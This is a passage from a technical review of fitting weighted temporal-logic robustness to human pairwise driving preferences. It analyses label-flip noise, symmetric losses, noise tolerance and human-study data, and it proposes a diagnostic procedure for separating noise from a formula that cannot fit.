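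In such a regression, every coefficient affects every household's prediction, so all of them are fitted over much the same range of probabilities. A min-max comparison involves only the weights that lead to two critical predicates, so one weight can be fitted entirely from comparisons with wide gaps and another entirely from comparisons with narrow ones. Meyer and Mittag warn that nonlinear models don't guarantee equal shrinkage even for ordinary regressions. *Bias in logistic regression due to imperfect diagnostic test results* credits Neuhaus with the main analysis for logistic regression, which again assumes that the explanatory variables don't affect the error rates.

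### Why wide gaps have the most leverage

Flipping an answer lowers the true valuation's log-likelihood from log σ(βΔ) to log σ(−βΔ), a drop of exactly βΔ because σ(x)/σ(−x) = exp(x). With β = 1, the drop is 0.2 for a pair with a gap of 0.2 and 11 for a pair with a gap of 11. In the second case, the flip makes the true valuation's likelihood about 60,000 times smaller than it would be with the correct answer.

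The gap between two scores can be large for reasons that have little to do with how strongly anyone prefers one option. If an engineer writes both rules of the running example in centimetres instead of metres, A's lead over B grows from 0.2 to 20, and a single labelling error then reduces the likelihood of equal weights by a factor of almost 500 million.

Violations also produce wide score gaps. Suppose trajectory E keeps its distance from the pedestrian but exceeds the speed limit by 10 m/s. With equal weights, A scores 1 and E scores −10. Halving the speed weight changes the scores to 0.5 and −5. If a driver picks A but the software records E, that record has a probability of about 0.000017 under equal weights and 0.0041 under the halved speed weight, so the odds shift by a factor of 244 towards the halved weight. Undoing this would take 22 consecutive answers of "A over B".

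The 2024 studies by Karagulle and colleagues avoided this case by showing people only legal trajectories. Their conference paper still has wide gaps between trajectories, though. At the setting they used with human participants, the best and worst of seventeen trajectories differ by at least 9.2 under every valuation.

Min-max robustness also limits a flip's effect to the weights that lead to the pair's two critical predicates. In the pair A and E, speed is critical for both cars, so the wrong record pushes the speed weight down and has no effect on the distance weight. The log-likelihood has a slope of about 11 toward a lower speed weight, whereas a correct record would push the weight up with a slope of about 0.0002.

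If labelling errors reverse one answer in ten on pairs like this one, and there is no other evidence about speed, the best-fitting speed weight is 0.20 when the true value is 1. Speeding then becomes a minor factor in the learned formula, although the safety guarantee still holds.

### Capping the cost of one wrong answer

Replacing σ(βΔ) with η + (1 − 2η)σ(βΔ) in the likelihood limits the effect of a single flipped label. A flip then lowers the log-likelihood of the true valuation by at most log((1 − η)/η), however large the gap Δ is. This bound is 2.2 at η = 0.1 and 4.6 at η = 0.01.

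| Gap Δ | Cost of a flip, ordinary fit | Cost of a flip, η = 0.1 | Pull of the wrong answer, ordinary fit | Pull of the wrong answer, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.05 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.20 | almost 1 | 0.0004 |

The last two columns give the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the gap, at β = 1. In the ordinary fit, the size of the slope for a wrong answer rises towards 1 as the gap grows. With a flip rate, it eventually shrinks, because a record that contradicts a very wide gap is probably a labelling error. For the pair A and E, the wrong record then has a probability of about 0.100 under equal weights and 0.103 under the halved speed weight, so it shifts the odds between the two weightings by a factor of 1.03, compared with 244 in the ordinary fit.

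Gradient search can stall if the starting weights are badly wrong, because correct answers can then look like slips and have little effect on the gradient. Sampling avoids this problem because it evaluates every candidate valuation and doesn't depend on a starting point. Adding a flip rate to the Bayesian update in the 2024 conference paper would change only the formula for the probability of an answer. Nobody seems to have published a test of this change with weighted robustness.

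Choosing η is harder. Answers at a single gap give only one frequency, which can't determine both η and β. Answers at different gaps can separate them, but many are needed. Suppose the weights are known, the true values are β = 1 and η = 0.1, and half the pairs have a gap of 1 and half a gap of 4. It would typically take more than 1,300 answers to favour the flip model by 99 to 1 over the best Bradley–Terry fit. With gaps of 1 and 10, it would take about 270. Twelve answers are too few to estimate η, so the modeller has to set it from other evidence, such as check questions with an obvious answer.

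Assuming too high a flip rate η also distorts the fitted sharpness. If nobody's answers flip but the modeller assumes η = 0.1, the fitted sharpness at a gap of 1 is 1.32 instead of 1. At a gap of 4, people choose the higher score 98% of the time, which is above the model's 90% ceiling, so the fitted sharpness is infinite. Assuming η = 0.01 overstates the sharpness by only 2% at a gap of 1 and 20% at a gap of 4, and it still limits the penalty for any single flip. A small flip rate is therefore a reasonable default even without evidence of flips.

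A correction for uniform flips can also increase bias when errors aren't uniform. In the actual food stamp surveys, unlike in the simulations, misreporting was related to the households' characteristics. The uncorrected probit overstated the effect of poverty by 18% in one survey, whereas random errors would have made the estimate too small. Meyer and Mittag found that estimators assuming random errors made the bias worse in every such case they examined.

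### Losses whose optimum survives uniform flips

Another approach leaves η out of the model and changes the loss. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, identified a sufficient condition, which for comparisons becomes

ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ) = K for every gap Δ,

where ℓ is the loss for a pair in which the recorded favourite leads by Δ, and K is a constant. Losses that meet this condition are called symmetric. To see why the condition helps, take a pair whose intended answer has a lead of Δ. With probability η, the record shows the opposite answer, so the expected loss is

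(1 − η) · ℓ(Δ) + η · ℓ(−Δ) = ηK + (1 − 2η) · ℓ(Δ).

If η is below one half, averaging over all pairs multiplies the error-free loss of every valuation by the same positive factor and adds the same constant, so the best valuation stays the best. The argument doesn't depend on the form of the score, so it applies to weighted robustness as well as to the classifiers Ghosh and colleagues considered. They show that none of the standard convex losses, including the logistic and hinge losses, meets the condition.

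| Loss | ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ) | Bounded? |
|---|---|---|
| Misordered pair counts 1 | 1, except at a tie | yes |
| 1/(1 + exp(MΔ)) | 1 | yes |
| The 2024 article's surrogate, M = 100 and ε = 0.01 | 1.46 at a tie, 1.0001 at a gap of 0.1 | yes |
| −Δ | 0 | no |
| Hinge with margin 1 | 2 up to a gap of 1, then 1 plus the gap | no |
| Logistic | 1.39 at a tie, 4.04 at a gap of 4 | no |

The surrogate in the 2024 article by Karagulle and colleagues is nearly symmetric. The small shift they added to discourage ties breaks the symmetry only for nearly tied pairs. Their penalty on large weights also departs from symmetry, because label flips shrink the differences in loss but leave the penalty unchanged. At η = 0.1, this has the same effect as making the penalty 25% stronger.

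For a short questionnaire, the loss needs to be bounded as well as symmetric, to limit the influence of each answer. The loss −Δ is symmetric but unbounded. With unlimited answers and a fixed scale for the weights, uniform label flips wouldn't change its optimum. But a single flip at a gap of 11 shifts the total loss by 22, and a dozen answers are too few to average that out.

Even for bounded losses, the result holds on average over all possible answers, so a particular set of answers can still favour the wrong valuation. With η = 0.1, a rival valuation that differs from the true one on a single answered pair will match more of the recorded answers than the true one 10% of the time. If they differ on three answered pairs, this falls to 2.8%. A good questionnaire therefore has several pairs that distinguish each plausible valuation from every other.

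Choosing the valuation that contradicts the fewest recorded answers also requires the flip rate to be the same for every pair, unless the formula can reproduce all the intended answers. *Noise Tolerance under Risk Minimization* (2011) proves that this counting method tolerates unequal error rates if some candidate makes no mistakes on error-free data, and gives a counterexample for other cases. The problem can arise with weighted formulas because they can produce only some of the possible rankings. Suppose one valuation contradicts two of a driver's intended answers and another contradicts three different ones, so the first is better. If the answers to those three pairs are flipped 30% of the time and the answers to the other two never are, the first valuation contradicts 2.9 of these five recorded answers on average and the second contradicts 2.1, so counting picks the second.

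Viewers who favour one position on the screen are less of a problem if the clips are shown in random order. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, show that different error rates for the two positions can be equivalent to one common rate, because swapping the two items reverses both the label and the sign of the gap. For example, if a viewer never errs when the better clip comes first and errs 20% of the time when it comes second, random ordering turns this into a flip rate of 10%. The order has to be random because if the pairs that test speed, for instance, always put the better clip second, they have a higher error rate than the rest.

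Symmetric losses tolerate random labelling errors but don't preserve the choice probabilities. According to *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021), the unrestricted optimum of such a loss depends only on which answer is more likely than not, so a 51% preference and a 99% preference lead to the same result. Knowing which answer is more likely is enough for a controller that picks the highest-scoring trajectory. Nishimori and colleagues likewise prove that a reward with the right ranking is sufficient to improve on a starting policy. Someone who also wants choice probabilities could hold the learned weights fixed and fit β afterwards, using a likelihood that includes η.

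### The noise test in the 2024 conference paper

Karagulle and colleagues (2024) seem to have published the only test of weighted robustness in a Bradley–Terry likelihood against simulated errors. They gave each simulated driver a true valuation from the sample and asked up to 12 questions. They set u, the highest probability that the model can assign to a choice against its own ranking, to 0.4. In 100 runs per scenario, the method returned the true valuation 96% of the time for the pedestrian crossing and 97% for overtaking. In the remaining runs, the returned valuation agreed with the true one on at least 89% of all pairs for the pedestrian crossing and at least 79% for overtaking.

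The simulated errors followed a particular rule. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the answer favoured by the true valuation. For each question, the researchers drew a random threshold between 1 − u and 1. If p exceeded the threshold, the driver gave the favoured answer, and otherwise the driver answered at random. Assuming that every threshold in the range was equally likely, the driver answered at random with probability (1 − p)/u and was wrong half of those times. The error rate is therefore

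(1 − p) / (2u) = 1.25 · (1 − p) at u = 0.4.

The fitted Bradley–Terry model predicts an error rate of 1 − p for each pair, and the simulated drivers erred 1.25 times as often. They guessed on the closest possible pairs and erred 1.25% of the time on a pair with p = 0.99. The test shows that the method still works when errors are slightly more frequent than it assumes. The test included no uniform flips and hardly any errors on pairs with wide gaps, where a wrong answer does the most harm. Karagulle and colleagues don't report how many of the 12 answers were wrong in a typical run.

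Uniform flips would be a much harder test, because at η = 0.1, 72% of twelve-answer questionnaires contain at least one flip. An answer that flips 10% of the time carries at most 0.53 bits about the valuation, so twelve answers carry at most 6.4 bits, enough to single out one valuation from about 80. With 1,000 equally likely candidates, no method could return the true one in more than 74% of runs, however it chose its questions. Agreement over all pairs would fall less than the rate of exact recovery, because many wrong valuations rank the trajectories almost correctly.

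### One flipped answer out of five

Karagulle and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that is relevant to single labelling errors, although they designed it for another purpose. A simulated robot had to visit one of two regions within 10 seconds, go on to a third region, stay inside the workspace and avoid an unsafe area. The researchers drew ten random weight valuations, generated a trajectory for each and grouped the trajectories into five pairs. They then prepared three sets of answers: an original set, a copy with one answer reversed, and a copy with all five reversed. For each set, their exact solver searched for weights that agreed with as many answers as possible, and a planner generated the trajectory with the highest weighted robustness.

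The three resulting trajectories were all different, and Karagulle and colleagues conclude that the method is responsive to even small changes in preferences. This is useful when a reversed answer reflects a real change of mind, but it also means that one wrong button press can change the robot's path. The solver can't distinguish the two cases, since both give it the same data.

Counting offers little protection here, even though it tolerates uniform flips. It can correct a flipped answer only if other answers conflict with it. The formula has dozens of weights, one for each time step under each temporal operator, and only five answers to constrain them, so the weights may be able to fit the flipped answer as easily as the original.

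Part of the difference between the trajectories may not come from the answers, since many valuations can share the best count. Rerunning the original five answers from a different starting point would show how much the trajectory varies when the data stay the same, but the paper doesn't include this. Reversing one answer among fifty would be another useful check. A trajectory with positive weighted robustness still meets the specification, whichever answers were wrong.

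### Errors that depend on the pair or the person

Two papers from 2026 go beyond a single flip rate, though neither uses temporal logic. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) give each pair of language-model answers its own flip probability, which they predict from the answers' length, how predictable their wording is, and the difference in learned reward. The choice probability has the form derived above, with η replaced by the pair's flip probability.

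In their main simulation, they reversed up to 40% of the training labels. On one dataset, a standard method's test accuracy fell from 68% to 52%, while their method's fell only from 73% to 71%. However, the simulated flips were a fixed function of features of the pair, and their method learned this pattern well enough that its fitted flip probabilities correlated strongly with the true ones. A viewer's accidental button presses would not follow a pattern that the method could learn.

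Letting the flip rate depend on the robustness gap could also make flips impossible to distinguish from a lower β, however many choices are collected. For example, someone with β = 1 and a flip rate of 25% for tiny gaps, 23.5% at a gap of 1 and 10.5% at a gap of 4 would have the same recorded choice probabilities as someone with β = 0.5 and no flips. For robustness scores, it would be safer to predict flips from something outside the formula, such as response time or how alike two clips look.

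Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate the items' rewards and each worker's reliability together, and report that their method is highly robust to careless or adversarial workers. Their model assumes that all workers share the same underlying rewards, so a worker who keeps disagreeing with the others is probably unreliable. But drivers have different tastes, and one who disagrees with the others about speed and distance may still be answering carefully.

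## Human data, and telling noise from a formula that cannot fit

Two studies, both published in 2024 by Karagulle and colleagues, have fitted weighted robustness to people's answers. In both, the learned weights contradicted some of what the participants said. Slips and hesitation could explain this, but so could a formula that cannot express what the participants wanted.

### Fifty pairs per scenario

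The 2024 study by Karagulle and colleagues had eight participants per scenario, aged 25 to 35. The researchers randomly split each person's 50 answers into 35 for training and 15 for testing, and repeated this ten times. The table gives the average share of answers that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Stop sign, training | Stop sign, test | Pedestrian, training | Pedestrian, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
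| Weighted robustness, sampled weights | 81.2% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 91.4% |
| Bradley–Terry on signal features | 82.7% | 75.7% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine on the same features | 78.9% | 76.7% | 88.3% | 88.7% |

Weighted robustness did best on both test sets, but eight people judging 50 pairs give only 400 answers per scenario. Its lead over the Bradley–Terry baseline is about 5 answers at the stop sign and 12 at the pedestrian crossing.

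We can't tell from these results which choice model is right. The first two methods differ in their utility, their number of parameters and the rule used to fit them, so we can't attribute the difference in their results to any one of these. Karagulle and colleagues also scored every method only on which trajectory it ranked higher. For given weights, that score stays the same if we halve β or replace the logistic function with the probit.

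Karagulle and colleagues used the repeated stop-sign questions to chart how consistently four participants answered, and report that all the methods predicted test answers less well when consistency was lower. Human noise would produce this pattern, because it makes answers harder for any method to predict. It would also explain why three different methods scored within 1.3 points of one another in the stop-sign scenario. But the scores could also be close because all three methods had too little data, since each had only 35 training pairs per person.

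Fifty pairs drawn from a hundred trajectories might not share any trajectories. In that case, the answers could not form a cycle, and only the repeated questions could reveal a contradiction.

### Twenty-one cases in a driving simulator

For the May 2024 conference paper, Karagulle and colleagues seated 11 people in a driving simulator with a 250-degree screen. Professional racing drivers had recorded 17 legal trajectories for each of two scenarios, following loose instructions such as "aggressive" or "cautious". For each question, participants watched two trajectories in a row, could replay either, and chose one. Each person answered at most 12 questions per scenario. The researchers set u, the highest probability the model allows for a choice against its own ranking, to 0.36. They discarded one person's overtaking data, which left 21 cases.

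The pedestrian formula includes limits on acceleration and jerk, which participants could see on the screen but not feel because the simulator's motion platform was switched off.

The returned weights agreed with 94% of the training answers. Each participant then answered three validation questions per scenario, which compared the trajectory with the highest learned score to the one with the lowest score, the one with the median score and a random one. The weights agreed with 79% of these answers, or 86% when the method had reached its 99% confidence threshold.

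These percentages correspond to 50 of 63 answers overall and 44 of 51 in the 17 high-confidence cases. In the four low-confidence cases, the weights matched six of the 12 answers, no better than chance. If the answers were independent, the 95% intervals would be roughly 68% to 88% overall and 74% to 93% for the high-confidence cases. The true uncertainty is larger because the three answers in each case involve the same top trajectory.

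The fitted model predicts much higher agreement than was observed. As calculated earlier, at u = 0.36 the top trajectory should almost never lose to the lowest-ranked one, and should lose to the median one at most 1% of the time. Against a random trajectory, it should lose at most about 7% of the time on average. If the returned weights were right, we would expect fewer than two disagreements in 63 answers, but there were 13, seven of them in high-confidence cases.

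Slips could explain the excess, but so could inaccurate weights. Even the error-free simulated drivers disagreed with the returned weights on more than a tenth of all pairs when their true weights were missing from the sample. Validation questions about the top trajectory may also produce unusually many disagreements with the weights, because the highest-scoring trajectory is likely to be one that the weights overrate.

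Karagulle and colleagues report no results from any other method for these participants, not even unweighted robustness, so we can't tell how much of the 79% is due to the learned weights. The formula must also have contributed much of each ranking, because linking 17 trajectories by comparisons takes at least 16 questions and participants answered at most 12.

Pedestrian trajectories 0 and 2 would make a good test. They follow a similar pattern, and the question-selection method never paired them for any of the six participants whose question logs the researchers kept. Yet Participant 3's learned weights rank them second and eleventh, and Participant 6's rank them thirteenth and fifth. Karagulle and colleagues take this as a sign that temporal logic captures more complex characteristics than the distance between signals does. But at u = 0.36, a gap of nine places implies that Participant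 3 would choose the higher-ranked trajectory at least 99% of the time, though they may never have compared the two. If Participant 3 hesitated between them, the model would be wrong about this pair.

The researchers had also expected people who replay clips often to be less consistent, but the data were inconclusive. In the pedestrian scenario, one participant asked for no replays and another for five, and the learned weights matched every answer from both.

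### A larger set of driving comparisons

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) collected far more answers for *The Reasonable Crowd*. Sixty-five experienced drivers compared pairs of simulated drives and picked the more reasonable drive in each pair. The public dataset contains 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair, across 92 traffic scenarios. Experts had written 14 driving rules, each with a score for how badly a drive violated it.

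In 763 pairs, at least 90% of the annotators chose the same drive, while in 180 pairs the split was 60 to 40 or closer. Helou and colleagues trained several models on which drive the majority preferred, but not on the size of the majority. The models' confidence still correlated with the annotators' agreement, at 0.66 for logistic regression and 0.73 for a random forest. This supports the idea that people disagree more when two drives score similarly.

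Disagreement between people can look like noise within one person. Suppose half of a crowd prefers A by a gap of 4 and the other half prefers B by the same gap. A then wins 50% of the comparisons, as if everyone were indifferent, even though each person would repeat their answer almost every time.

Helou and colleagues also tested a rulebook, which ranks drives by the most important rule they break. It matched the crowd's label on 78.9% of the pairs it could compare, while the median annotator agreed with the label 84.1% of the time. The labels came from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the annotations, so they form a consistent ranking even where majority votes might have formed a cycle.

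Fitting weighted robustness to this dataset would answer a different question from the one addressed in the two 2024 studies. The average drive broke four rules and only about 4% of drives broke none, so the data mostly show how people rank violations. Helou and colleagues also warn that comfort and speed are hard to judge from a simulation.

### Rankings that no weights can produce

A formula can disagree with someone who never makes a mistake. In their 2026 paper on ranking, Karagulle and colleagues show this with the formula "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0", whose weighted robustness is min(w₁x, w₂y), and four signals of one time step each:

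s₁ = (8, 1/8), s₂ = (2, 1/2), s₃ = (1/2, 2), s₄ = (1/8, 8).

Only the ratio w₁/w₂ affects the order. As it rises, signals with a large y overtake signals with a large x:

| w₁/w₂ | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| below 1/16 | s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄ |
| 1/16 to 1/4 | s₂, s₁, s₃, s₄ |
| 1/4 to 1 | s₂, s₃, s₁, s₄ |
| 1 to 4 | s₃, s₂, s₄, s₁ |
| 4 to 16 | s₃, s₄, s₂, s₁ |
| above 16 | s₄, s₃, s₂, s₁ |

Of the 24 possible rankings of four signals, Karagulle and colleagues count seven as reachable, the number quoted earlier, but the definition gives only the six above. Their list includes two rankings that would need the ratio to be both above and below 1, and it leaves out the fourth row of the table. Only six rankings are reachable because two swaps happen at the same ratio, 1. A slight change to one signal would separate the swaps and make a seventh ranking reachable.

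Seven is also the most rankings this formula can produce for any four signals. Each pair of signals swaps places at most once as the ratio rises, so d signals with positive margins have at most 1 + d(d − 1)/2 reachable rankings. For 17 signals, that is 137 of about 356 trillion possible rankings. Driving formulas also have weights for each time step, so they can usually produce many more.

Karagulle and colleagues call a formula rank-realizable over a set of signals if its weights can produce every ranking of them. Its rank-capacity is the size of the largest such set. For the formula above, the rank-capacity is 2, because three signals have six rankings and the formula can produce at most four of them.

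Joining the formula to itself with "or" makes all 24 rankings reachable. The new formula is true in the same cases as the old one, so the safety guarantee still holds, but each copy has its own weights. For example, x and y could have weights 7.2 and 0.3 in the first copy and 0.35 and 6.4 in the second, with the two copies weighted equally. The first copy then determines the scores of s₄ (0.9, from x) and s₃ (0.6, from y), and the second determines those of s₁ (0.8, from y) and s₂ (0.7, from x). Every signal now has its own critical predicate with its own weight, so we can change each score separately and put the signals in any order.

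Joining the formula to itself with "and" adds just as many weights but no new rankings, because a minimum of two minimums is a single minimum, with one effective weight on x and one on y. For "x ≥ 0 or y ≥ 0", joining the formula to itself with "or" adds no new rankings, while "and" raises the best rank-capacity that Karagulle and colleagues could establish from 2 to 4.

They also provide a test for larger formulas, which is to search for weights that give all the trajectories the same score, with a different critical predicate or time step for each. If such weights exist, small changes to them can produce any ranking. If none exist, the test is inconclusive, because the formula may still be rank-realizable.

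For a robot navigation task with 12 similar trajectories, the test found no such weights. The same formula has a rank-capacity of at least 45, but those 45 signals need not be paths a robot could follow. The paper doesn't apply the test to the driving formulas from the two human studies.

### A consistent person who looks noisy

Suppose someone always prefers s₄ to s₁, s₁ to s₂ and s₂ to s₃. This person likes a large margin on one rule better than moderate margins on both. No weights in the original formula match more than three of their six pairwise answers. The constant-error model would therefore estimate a flip rate of 50%, the same as for someone who answers by tossing a coin.

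A Bradley–Terry fit would also wrongly count the mismatch as noise. When we fit both the weights and β to these answers, the best model ranks the signals s₄, s₃, s₂, s₁. It estimates that the person picks the lower-scoring signal 26% of the time on average. More answers of the same kind would not change this estimate. If we join the formula to itself with "or" and use the weights given above, all six answers match, and the fitted temperature falls to zero.

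### When no single utility fits

Some answers don't fit any utility, whatever formula we use. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start with how often each item beats each other item it meets, which comparison data can always provide. A Bradley–Terry model reproduces these frequencies exactly only if, as described earlier, the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C equal the odds of A over C.

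Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the frequencies don't follow this rule, the fit finds the utilities with the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how poorly one set of probabilities predicts another, and the average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. The proof doesn't depend on the form of the score, so it also covers weighted robustness.

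The fit can therefore depend on which questions we ask. Suppose a person picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 75% of the time. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best-fitting utilities are equal, and the model predicts 50% for every pair. If the first two pairs appear ten times as often as the third, the model predicts 69% for A over B and 83% for A over C, although the person picks A over C only 25% of the time. So a method that chooses its own questions could learn different weights for the same person depending on which questions it asks.

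Stable estimates also don't show that the model fits. In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues fitted two sets of 131,072 comparisons, one that followed a Bradley–Terry model and one that didn't. The learned scores came about equally close to their targets in both. But the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points for the second set and 2.8 for the first.

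People may also find two options incomparable. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* treats "equally good" and "incomparable" as separate answers. In its example, a robot bee pollinates a garden, and its supervisor most wants it to pollinate tulips first and then another kind of flower. But the supervisor can't compare pollinating only tulips with pollinating two kinds of flower starting with daisies or orchids.

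If two options are equally good, anything better than one is also better than the other. This need not hold if they are incomparable. A driving study could use this difference to find out why someone wavers between two clips. The researchers would improve every margin of one clip until the person reliably prefers it to the original, then ask them to compare the improved clip with the other one. Someone who was indifferent should now choose the improved clip, while someone who finds the two incomparable may still waver.

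Learning such preferences exactly is difficult because deciding whether an automaton of a given size can reproduce a set of answers is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The paper's learning problem also assumes that every answer is correct.

A rulebook can also leave a pair undecided even when most people prefer the same drive. The rulebook that Helou and colleagues tested left 118 of the 1,682 pairs incomparable, mostly because it doesn't rank clearance on the car's left against clearance on the car's right. In one such pair, 11 of 14 annotators chose the same drive.

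### A diagnostic procedure

The possible causes of disagreement leave different traces in the data:

| Cause | Same question asked again | Errors at wide gaps | Best weights for the stable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitation between close options | answers change on close pairs | almost none | match all of them |
| Slips | answers sometimes change on any pair | a constant rate | match nearly all of them |
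| The search missed the best weights | answers stay the same | possibly many | match all of them |
| The formula can't produce the ranking | answers stay the same | possibly many | always miss some |

Researchers should begin by repeating questions, because this measures inconsistency without relying on any formula. If a person gives their more common answer to a pair with probability p, they give the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the best possible prediction is right with probability p. If they repeat a share c of their answers across all pairs, the best possible accuracy is between c and (1 + √(2c − 1))/2. For someone who repeats 80% of their answers, this is between 80% and 89%.

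At the stop sign, the learned weights predicted 77% of the test answers. If a participant gives the same answer to only 65% of repeated questions, no model could do better than 77%. If they give the same answer to 90%, at least 13 of the 23 missing points must have another cause, such as the formula, the search or a lack of training data. This calculation assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, so the repeats should come late and show the clips in the opposite order. Fifty repeated questions would give the repeat rate c to within about 11 points.

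The next step is to keep only the pairs with stable answers and see whether any weights reproduce all of them. If the stable answers contain a cycle, no utility can reproduce them. Otherwise, the exact solver from the group's 2025 paper can look for such weights, which random sampling might miss. If the solver finishes and some answers don't match, the formula probably can't fit the person's preferences. One unmatched pair is weak evidence of this, because at a flip rate of 10% a person makes the same slip twice on 1% of pairs. Asking the doubtful questions a third time would help.

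A perfect match can also be uninformative if the formula is very flexible. To check this, researchers can replace the answers with random ones and see how often some choice of weights matches them all. In the example with four signals, the six pairs have 64 possible sets of answers. The original formula can match 6 of these sets, or 9%, and the version joined by "or" can match 24, or 38%. A perfect match is therefore better evidence for the original formula. The "or" version can fit any set of answers that contains no cycle, even if some of those answers are slips.

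The next step is to plot the error rate against the robustness gap, using answers held out from the fit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the error rate falls toward zero as the gap widens, while with slips it levels off at the flip rate. A formula that cannot fit may also produce errors at wide gaps, but the person will give the same "wrong" answer when asked again. Breaking down the simulator study's 13 disagreements by type of validation question could give a rough version of this plot. Any disagreement about the highest- and lowest-scoring trajectories would be hard to explain as hesitation.

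Grouping the errors by critical predicate also helps. Slips should be spread across the predicates in proportion to the number of questions about each. Suppose a person contradicts the learned weights on 10 of 50 pairs, and speed is critical in half of the 50. If the errors were spread at random, all ten would fall on speed pairs about once in 3,000 times, and at least eight would about 4% of the time. A cluster like this suggests that the speed predicate has the wrong shape or that the formula lacks a rule about something related to speed, such as harsh braking. Helou and colleagues similarly used their data to find possible improvements to their rules and ideas for new ones.

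Finally, researchers can compare models by the probability they give to answers held out from training. Unlike accuracy, this measure can distinguish links, such as a logistic curve with and without a flip rate, as well as ways of aggregating margins. The held-out pairs should involve trajectories that don't appear in training, since a misjudged clip can affect every pair that includes it. With 17 trajectories, holding out three reserves 45 of the 136 pairs. Helou and colleagues similarly kept whole scenarios apart.

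If researchers fit a separate flip rate for each model, a high flip rate can hide the errors of a poor formula. They can avoid this by estimating the flip rate from repeated questions and using that estimate in every model they compare. A person with a flip rate of 10% who answers each pair twice will contradict themselves on 18% of even the easiest pairs, so repeating a few obvious comparisons gives an estimate that doesn't depend on any formula.
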